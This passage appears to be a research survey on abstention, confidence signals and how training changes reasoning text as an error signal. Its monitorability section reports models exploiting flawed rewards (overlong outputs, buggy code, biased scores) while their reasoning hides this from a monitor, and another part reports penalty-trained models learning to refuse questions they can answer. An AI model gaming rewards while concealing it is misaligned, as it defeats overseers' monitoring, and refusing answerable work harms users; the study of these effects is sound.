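In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin start from the premise that reasoning text often becomes misleading on difficult tasks, where an error signal is needed most. Their method instead tracks how the text moves between general plans and fine details. The shape of this movement predicted a software engineering agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89. The method didn't work on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on reasoning from Qwen3-30B.

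Other studies suggest how hard problems could produce misleading text. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a small DeepSeek model's attempts at competition mathematics. The model often made errors early, and the steps that followed were consistent with those errors, so a reader who checked each step only against the previous one would find little wrong.

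Reasoning text can also mislead a model that is checking its own work. Xu (2026) had DeepSeek models write biographies and then judge individual facts in them (*Can You Trust What I Think?*). In preliminary results, the models were more easily misled when they saw their full reasoning than when they saw only the fact. The certainty expressed in the reasoning matched factual accuracy to some degree, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. A small separate classifier did best when it saw both the fact and the related sentences of reasoning, so the reasoning still contained useful information.

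These results fit the premise but don't show how much worse the signal gets with difficulty. Harder tasks also have a higher base error rate, which raises selective error at a given coverage even if AUROC stays the same.

### What these AUROCs mean for coverage

AUROC doesn't determine coverage at a given error limit, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that the base error rate is 20% and that the signal follows a normal distribution for right answers and another, with the same spread but a higher average, for wrong ones. The highest possible coverage is then:

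| AUROC | Selective error at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 84% | 68% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 78% | 53% |
| 1 | 89% | 84% | 81% |

Pandey and colleagues' method has an average AUROC of 0.79 and a selective error of 10.3% at 71% coverage, and it fits this model well.

Many of the text signals above have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80. That is enough to halve a 20% error rate while still answering many of the questions, but meeting a 1% limit on errors would mean abstaining on almost all of them. Confirming with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would also require at least 230 accepted answers with no errors. At 3% coverage, a designer would have to label more than 7,000 questions to get that many.

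At low coverage, real signals can do better than the model predicts if they identify an unusually safe group of answers. Answers without any hedging had an error rate of 3.9% at 25% coverage, and Pandey and colleagues argue that the true rate was lower. They checked the 54 answers marked wrong and judged only 8 to be clear mistakes, blaming the others on grading problems or ambiguous questions. This would put the error rate at 0.6%, which may be too low because they checked only the answers marked wrong and would have missed any wrong answers that the grader had passed.

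### Predicting errors without a faithful account

Reasoning text is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, but unfaithful text can still predict errors. If hard questions lead to both more hedging and more mistakes, a count of hedges will predict mistakes even when the written steps didn't influence the answer. The explanations in the classroom study justified labels after the fact, and Ahtisham and colleagues don't assume they were faithful.

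Faithful reasoning text can also fail to reveal an error. A model that has learned a false date and reasons correctly from it may describe its reasoning accurately and without hedging, yet give a wrong answer.

Measured faithfulness also depends on how the model's internal confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence expressed in a text with three such estimates. Faithfulness scores were typically lower and more scattered with the estimate from repeated sampling than with the other two.

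The accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' probe shows only that the model's activations contain information related to errors, which could include question difficulty. They interpret it more strongly, as evidence that models detect their own errors but conceal them. Attempts to use the information in the activations to correct the reasoning mostly failed. Removing the error-related direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and inserting activations from a correct attempt lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. The paper therefore describes the signal as diagnostic rather than causal.

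An abstention rule needs only a correlation between the reasoning text and errors, but a change in how the model writes can break that correlation. In their mathematics experiments, Gu and colleagues told the models to leave out self-corrections and words such as "wait" and "but". Under this instruction, a hedging threshold set on ordinary reasoning text could let many more answers pass, whether or not they were right. Further training can change the text in similar ways.

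## Training a model to abstain compared with setting a threshold afterwards

A designer who can train the model has to choose between abstention training, in which the model learns to output either an answer or a refusal, and setting a threshold afterwards. In the second approach, the designer trains the model only to answer correctly, freezes it, and uses a threshold on an error signal to select which answers to release.

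*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to abstain with setting a threshold afterwards. Abstention training can use examples or rewards. R-Tuning finds training questions that the model can't answer, labels them "I don't know" and trains the model on those labels. TruthRL uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

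In principle, such rewards lead to Chow's rule. With a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). A penalty of 4 sets this minimum at 80%, equivalent to the risk threshold of 0.2 in the earlier examples, so the model would answer bands A and B. With a penalty of 1, it would also answer C. In practice, training can produce a very different policy.

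### How a penalty can teach a weak model to stop trying

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies models that have to finish within a fixed number of tokens. Such a model can reason until it runs out of tokens, and so avoid wrong answers without ever refusing.

Their reinforcement learning method samples eight attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the average of the eight. Attempts above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose that two attempts are right, four are wrong and two run out of tokens:

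| Outcome | Attempts | Reward minus average, penalty of 1 | Reward minus average, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Unfinished | 2 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

With a penalty of 1, training favors not answering whenever fewer than half of the submitted answers to a problem are right, as in this example, where two of six are. With a penalty of 0.25, the limit is 20%. If no attempt is right, the penalty still favors unfinished attempts over wrong ones, even though the group contains no solution to learn from. Without a penalty, all eight rewards in such a group are equal, so the group has no effect on training.

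Declining a problem with a one-in-three chance of success is sensible if that chance is fixed. During training it isn't, because the model improves by trying. Chen and Li describe this with two numbers: a, the chance that the model attempts an answer, and q, the chance that an attempt is right. For a penalty of 1 and one choice of learning speed, their attempt–solver model is:

- rate of change of a = a(1 − a)(2q − 1)
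- rate of change of q = a × q(1 − q)

While q is below one half, attempts become rarer. Accuracy keeps rising, but more slowly as attempts disappear. The model recovers only if q passes one half before the attempts run out, which in this case requires a starting value of a above (1 − 2q)²:

| Starting accuracy of attempts | Attempts needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 64% |
| 20% | more than 36% |
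| 30% | more than 16% |
| 40% | more than 4% |

In Chen and Li's equations, a model that starts at 20% accuracy and attempts half of the problems eventually solves all of them. One that starts at the same accuracy but attempts a quarter of them eventually stops attempting problems, and its accuracy stalls at about 31%. Without a penalty, both would recover. The equations describe a possible mechanism, and Chen and Li did not fit them to real training. Chen and Li also show that the same penalty would increase the number of right answers under a different update rule.

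Their experiments fit the mechanism. They trained Qwen3-8B on 400 competition problems from a collection called DAPO, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. If the reasoning went on too long, the system cut it off to leave room for an answer. On 500 new problems, the results were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% |
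| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% |

Before training, the model got 28.6% right and 10.6% wrong, so training with a penalty of 1 changed almost nothing. Each penalty had only one training run, compared with two runs for training without a penalty.

### Refusing questions that the model can answer

A penalty can also make a model refuse easy questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models that first choose whether to answer. If the model answers with probability p, the effect of the reward on that choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its effect on the choice contains the same factor. Once a model refuses nearly everything, neither the reward nor this penalty does much to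 make it answer again.

In that analysis, this collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, which for the four bands is true at any penalty above 4. Questions must also share part of the mechanism that determines whether the model answers, so that training on hard questions makes it refuse easy ones too.

One experiment tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracking 500 that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though the model still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. Removing the reward signal from only the hard training questions kept the median at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

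The size of the penalty may not have the intended effect either. Some training methods divide each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If the model answers in only one attempt in a group and abstains in the others, this division makes a penalty of 9 equivalent to a penalty of 1, so the break-even accuracy falls to 50%. With an intended penalty of 4, training could then push the model to answer in band C, where it is right 64% of the time and should abstain.

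TruthRL has reduced wrong answers without making the model refuse excessively. Che and colleagues point out that it already uses a penalty of 1, so this distortion doesn't affect it. They add that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them was a good strategy.

### Tail-CRC

Chen and Li's own method, Tail-CRC, leaves the penalty out of training:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only for right answers within the token limit.
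2. The designer freezes the model, which then makes one attempt at each problem in a calibration set.
3. Conformal risk control uses the error signals of the wrong answers to set a threshold for marginal error.
4. For a new problem, the model makes one attempt, and the system releases the answer if it is complete and its signal is below the threshold.

The signal is the average of the largest tenth of the token surprises in the answer span, which is the explanation and final answer that follow the reasoning. A token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. If a span has 40 tokens, four with a probability of 0.2 and the rest 0.99, the signal is the average of the four largest surprises, which is 1.61. The average over all 40 would be 0.17.

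Adding up all the surprises would penalize long answers, and in one test that sum had an AUROC of only 0.111. Using only the final boxed answer misses doubts in the explanation. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems not used for training, the AUROC was 0.628 for the boxed answer and 0.756 for the largest tenth. A plain average over the answer span worked about as well, scoring higher in 18 of 36 comparisons, so using the largest tenth is not essential.

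With 300 calibration problems from Omni-MATH and a 6.5% limit, the threshold could let through at most 18 wrong calibration answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as shares of all test problems, with a separate calibration for each row:

| Problems and token limit | Right, before threshold | Wrong, before | Right, after threshold | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 | 41.4% | 18.9% | 33.9% | 7.1% |
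| DAPO, 8,000 | 57.5% | 26.4% | 39.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 29.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 5.8% |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 38.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 6.5% |

On Omni-MATH with the shorter limit, wrong submissions fell from 30.3% to 5.8%, but the system also withheld 43% of the model's correct answers. The 5.8% is a marginal error, measured over all problems. The system answered only 22.5% of them, so about 26% of the answers it released were wrong.

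To compare the training methods fairly, Chen and Li gave each penalty-trained model its own threshold with the same 6.5% limit. At 4,000 tokens, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was:

| Training | DAPO | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Tail-CRC) | 26.8 | 10.8 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 21.8 | 7.0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 19.6 | 8.3 |
| Penalty of 1, with an option to abstain | 21.2 | 8.3 |

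Tail-CRC's advantage is clear on DAPO. On Omni-MATH, its leads over the milder penalty and over the model with an option to abstain are too small to distinguish from zero. At 8,000 tokens on Omni-MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 1 kept 4 points more right answers than Tail-CRC. Training without a penalty produces more right answers overall, but the threshold may not be able to separate as many of them from the wrong ones.

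### One operating point against a curve

A designer can reach any point on the risk–coverage curve by changing a threshold, but a model trained to abstain normally has one coverage and one selective error. Adding a threshold can reduce that model's coverage further. Increasing its coverage is harder, because the model has not answered the questions it declined.

Retraining with a different reward for abstaining may not change coverage as intended. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which should put the break-even accuracy at 75%, 50% and 25% respectively. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine model-dataset pairs. In the ninth, it fell from 45.5% to 38.2% as the reward for abstaining decreased, when it should have risen.

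A fair comparison between a model trained to abstain and one with a threshold set afterwards requires both to answer the same share of questions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

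Even at equal coverage, a lower error rate can come from better answers instead of better abstention. In the four-band example, accepting A and B leaves 38 wrong answers out of 700, because the 300 withheld answers include 162 of the 200 wrong ones. Suppose an abstention-trained version also answers 700 questions. It withholds only 155 of the answers that were originally wrong, but training has corrected a net 14 others, which leaves 200 − 155 − 14 = 31 wrong answers. Its selective error is lower (4.4% compared with 5.4%), although it is worse at choosing what to withhold.

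Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with TruthRL. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL model declined, and 84.6% of those declined by a semantic entropy threshold applied to the original model at the same coverage. TruthRL's advantage came from more accurate answers to the questions it attempted.

They therefore trained the same models only for accuracy and added a threshold on a probe of their activations. The table shows the average selective error over three models and three sets of factual questions, with the threshold set to match each abstention-trained model's coverage. UCPO is a reward-based method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

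| Abstention training method | Its selective error | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained models had a lower error rate than the three versions of TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Their average advantage was 1.5 points, but this came entirely from Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two models. The two designs therefore have similar error rates, and the main reason to prefer the threshold is that the designer can change it later.

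### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also improve the error signal itself and leave the threshold for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their reward, called RLCR, is:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of being right, q. That highest average is q², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more on average. Without the extra point for being right, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more on average than an honest attempt at a hard question.

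On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, RLCR reduced the average calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. It also raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.69, but the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had a higher AUROC, 0.72. On six other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probability.

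Che and colleagues recommend a similar design, with a larger reward for being right, because a model that always answers can't collapse into refusal. In their single run, a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. They read confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test confidence stated in words.

### Training on selective prediction

A threshold needs only a good ranking of answers by confidence, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards that directly. Its method, RLSR, ranks about 1,500 answers by stated confidence and gives each a weight that increases with rank, from about 0.7 at the median to 4.6 at the 99th percentile. The reward is plus the weight for a right answer and minus the weight for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is penalized much more than a hesitant one.

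On HotpotQA, the area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.44, compared with 0.51 for RLCR and 0.56 for training on correctness alone. At 10% coverage, 66.0% of the answers were right, compared with 53.5% and 45.5%, respectively. The average calibration error was 0.24, worse than RLCR's 0.05.

Luo and colleagues also set thresholds to target 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, where the models were right 57% to 59% of the time overall. RLSR answered 3.0% of the test questions with 78.9% accuracy, and RLCR answered 1.4% with 72.2%. These figures come from only about 38 and 18 answers, so they are weak evidence that RLSR is more reliable.

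*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) builds the threshold into the reward. For each of several error limits, its method, CARE, finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the accepted answers in a batch within the limit. Correct answers earn more reward the further their confidence is above this threshold, and wrong answers earn more the further theirs is below it. Models trained with RLCR mostly state round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so a threshold has to accept or reject large groups of answers together. CARE therefore adds rewards for varied confidence values.

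With a 5% limit on selective error, coverage on mathematics problems rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE. The varied values alone account for part of this gain, since coverage was 16.3% without the threshold reward. These figures use the threshold that worked best on the test answers, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably give lower coverage. With a smaller Gemma 4 model, coverage was 0.7%.

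Their adapted version of RLSR could not answer any problems of the kinds it was trained on at a 5% limit, and its area under the curve was worse than RLCR's. This conflicts with Luo and colleagues' results. The two papers probably tested HotpotQA differently, since RLCR's area was 0.51 in one and 0.061 in the other. Neither result establishes which reward is better.

### Abstaining partway through an answer

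Davidov and colleagues treat abstention as an action the model can take before any token. A correct final answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong answer receives 0, and abstaining receives a fixed reward in between. The best estimate of the reward for continuing is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. Under their rule, the model abstains as soon as this probability falls below the reward for abstaining. For example, if that reward is 0.3 and a bad step lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the model abstains after that step.

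If these chances are known exactly, the rule provably earns at least as much on average as always answering or deciding from the question alone. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point in the text to decide, because the model might have recovered from the bad step.

The method draws its theory from reinforcement learning but leaves the language model unchanged. A small network estimates the chance of success from the model's activations at each token, and the designer can change the threshold at any time. With this method, Phi-3 reached 64% accuracy at 10% coverage on OlympiadBench, compared with 34% for the best alternative. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 91%, compared with 75%. The alternatives included fine-tuning the model to produce an abstention token, which often did no better than answering every question.

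Waiting for some of the reasoning before deciding saves fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone. The rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens at 90% coverage, and 92% to 95% as many at 10% coverage.

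## How further training changes reasoning text as a signal

A threshold set for a frozen model is meant only for that model, but developers often train the model further to make it more accurate or cheaper to run. Each round of training can change the reasoning text and how well that text predicts errors.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why further training can make reasoning text a less useful signal of error. Training shapes the text to help the model produce an output that earns a high reward. A separate reader then uses the same text to predict something about that output, which works only if the text still contains the necessary information in a form the reader can use. The reward doesn't ensure that it does. For example, a reward for correct answers is the same whether or not the model writes "maybe" before a doubtful step. If hedging doesn't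 help the model reach the right answer, training can remove it, and the reader can then no longer use it to predict errors.

Most experiments on this problem test monitors, which are language models that read reasoning text to detect misbehavior. An abstention rule has to predict honest mistakes instead, so applying these results to abstention is an inference. The two tasks may differ a lot, because a model that has learned to exploit a faulty test does so regularly and its reasoning could in principle describe the exploit, whereas a model that misremembers a date may have nothing to describe.

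### Flawed rewards

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks. For each task, they trained one version with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a flawed reward:

| Task | Matching reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
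| Score two responses that people had rated equal, one from Gemini and one from Claude | Equal scores | A much higher score for Gemini |
| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all |

Both versions used the same prompts, and the rewards depended only on the output. By the end of training, models with a flawed reward exploited it in 87% of their outputs on average, while the controls produced such outputs 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploiting outputs. On the length task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even when the output was about three times too long.

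The programming task is the closest of the three to error prediction, because every exploiting output there is a wrong program. The monitor could detect these errors when the reasoning included a draft of the code. In some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

One possible explanation is that the prompt and the reward contradicted each other. To test this, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The average score hardly changed, going from 0.21 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detections and false alarms. The problem can therefore occur without an open contradiction.

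Their remedy, reward-description training, makes the model write about what the reward favors:

1. After a first training run, a language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favors.
2. The researchers keep the description that most increases the reward of the original model when they add it to the prompt.
3. They train the original model again, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts.
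4. Each update treats the attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to write the description in its reasoning without seeing it.

The monitor flagged 85% of the outputs that exploited the reward, up from 18%. In one programming example, the reasoning included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still exploited the reward in 79% of outputs, so the training mostly made the behavior visible instead of removing it. False alarms also increased, especially for the correctly trained models on the scoring task. In an abstention system, a false alarm means withholding a correct answer. The method is less likely to help with mistakes that no reward encouraged, because its descriptions cover only behavior that the reward encourages.

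Training pressure applied directly to the text that a monitor reads can also make that text less informative.

### Shorter reasoning

Shorter reasoning takes less compute to generate, so developers may reward brevity. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that took correctness into account. A language model then rated each reasoning text from 0 to 4, once on whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output and once on whether a person could understand it. The final score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

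On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning text's average score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200, a total drop of about 8%. The text was still mostly complete and readable. But the score doesn't measure how well the text predicts errors, because a clear and complete argument from a false premise could get full marks.

Shortening reasoning text can disrupt an error signal even when the text remains readable. The earlier text with six hedges and two checks had a hedge-to-verify ratio of 2. If training halves both counts, the ratio falls to 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5, and if it removes all the hedges, the ratio falls to zero. The answer may be the same in all three cases. Text length is also an error signal, and a length penalty could weaken it by making the texts more similar in length.

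Some of the removed text may have had little effect on the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the average length fell from 71 sentences to 24, while the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer went from 41.9% to 37.4%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. A passage with no effect on the answer can still predict an error, as unfaithful hedging can.

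### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. The objective is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the question, Z is the reasoning and O is the output. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the question is known.

To estimate it, the model writes n reasoning texts for a question, each followed by an output. The reward for text i is:

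reward = (1 / length of output i) × ln(P(output i | question, text i) / average of P(output i | question, text k) over all n texts)

Suppose an output is one token long and has a probability of 0.9 given its own reasoning, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 given three other texts. The average of the four is 0.4, so the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 0.81. If the output has a probability of 0.9 given each of the four texts, the reward is ln(1) = 0.

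The full method also caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of texts, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. It limits how much the relation between a given text and its output can change, to discourage the model from developing a private code. The method needs no labels or feedback from a monitor.

The table shows the results after 200 steps of shortening, followed by this training:

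| Questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training questions came from GPQA, so the smaller recoveries on the other two sets show how far the effect carried over.

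The method also improved predictions for a model whose reasoning had not been shortened. Two monitors and a probe of the model's activations used part of a reasoning text to predict whether the response would be safe. All three improved on all three safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and the probe's rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

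Predicting a wrong answer is harder. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the group had shown that information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for predicting one of its properties. If Y is the property, such as whether the answer is wrong, then:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is any other information the reasoning contains about the output. Training can increase the total by increasing only the second term. For example, reasoning that ends with "so the result is 12" makes the output predictable, but a reader who can't solve the problem still doesn't know whether 12 is right. An abstention rule usually has the answer already, so predicting it from the reasoning adds nothing.

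The objective also helps little with repeated mistakes. If every attempt leads to the same short wrong answer with about the same probability, every reward is close to zero, as in the example with four probabilities of 0.9.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning

When training rewards only correct answers and the required format, a model's reasoning often becomes easier to monitor at first, but monitorability then levels off or declines (Guan and other researchers, cited in Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this on two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They added hints to questions and checked whether a monitor could detect a hint's influence from the reasoning.

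The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Averaged over both models and several kinds of test, it changed as follows:

| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
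| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the highest score in the period, which exaggerates the early gains if the scores are noisy. Still, the results are evidence against a steady decline under ordinary training. Scores depended heavily on the training data, and higher task accuracy didn't reliably come with a higher score. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science questions lowered its score on the programming tests.

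Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. The narrower range could harm abstention. If wrong answers vary less between attempts, agreement becomes a weaker error signal, as in Althoubi's comparison of models with reasoning on and off.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also analyzes a measurement problem in hint tests. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 cases with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint caused at least 40 of the 60 answers. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, it may have detected as many as 30 of those 40, or as few as 10 if the other 20 flags were on answers the model would have given anyway. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, but a common scoring method gives 75%. In one of the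 paper's training experiments, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

### Stated confidence after training for correctness

Studies of stated confidence deal with honest mistakes, so they are more directly relevant to abstention. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, rewarding only correct answers. On AIME problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy only where confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

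They argue that overconfidence follows from the reward, because the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. Their proof doesn't establish this, since a model that splits its probability equally between two correct responses also earns the full reward. Other features of training must therefore determine whether extreme confidence appears.

Overconfidence alone doesn't harm a threshold, because a designer can recalibrate the values if they still rank the answers well. Damani and colleagues measured both calibration and ranking in Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on HotpotQA questions:

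| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Average calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | After | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Calibration improved on HotpotQA, probably because the model gave more right answers while remaining very confident. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. In both cases, the model's stated confidence became no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it had been barely better than chance before. A separate classifier that read the trained model's reasoning and answers had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, so the text could still help predict errors when stated confidence could not.

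Rewarding calibration may not restore the ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues to Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

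They trace this to the confidence values that models use before training. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of a value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so low values rarely become common. The model can improve its average calibration by moving between a few high values without learning which answers are wrong. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the same reward did improve the ranking, so the result seems to depend on the starting model or the task.

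Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values. Each target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the answer, which counts as 1 or 0. If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of examples for each target value. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and ranking for all five methods they tested, and accuracy was similar.

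Ma and colleagues instead give the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, so that the calibration reward doesn't affect how the model solves the problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's average calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary training.

### Reasoning training and willingness to abstain

Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to decline a question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because a key fact is missing or a premise is false. Two reasoning models abstained on these questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were developed from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most.

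Tülu 3's developers released a version of the models after each stage of training, so the effects of the stages can be separated. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, which used example responses and preferences between responses, but it got worse on questions with missing context. It then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Giving a reasoning model more tokens to think raised its accuracy but didn't improve abstention, and made it worse on one dataset.

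The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. An abstention rule could use these doubts, but counting every expression of doubt as an abstention also produced more false alarms, especially for s1, a model trained to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in models that internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain.

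Unanswerable questions are only some of the cases in which a system should abstain. A model can decline all of them and still give confident wrong answers to ordinary questions. The benchmark therefore shows how training changes the model's own decision to abstain, but not whether an external error signal still ranks its answers correctly.

### Error predictors before and after training

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested error predictors before and after supervised fine-tuning on short answers, rather than reinforcement learning on reasoning. They fine-tuned three models on three sets of factual questions and measured seven signals based on the models' outputs or token probabilities, as well as probes of their activations.

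The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights:

| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.701 → 0.741 | 0.767 → 0.772 | 0.705 → 0.768 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.698 → 0.762 | 0.719 → 0.782 | 0.679 → 0.789 |
| Average token entropy | 0.730 → 0.723 | 0.723 → 0.680 | 0.668 → 0.706 |
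| Activation probe | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.775 → 0.728 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this set by at most 3.1 points, but it changed which signal worked best. In all three models, the probability of the whole answer went from the weakest or second-weakest of these four signals to the strongest. A designer who chose a signal before fine-tuning and kept it would have missed this improvement, and one who chose a probe would have ended up with a less accurate signal.

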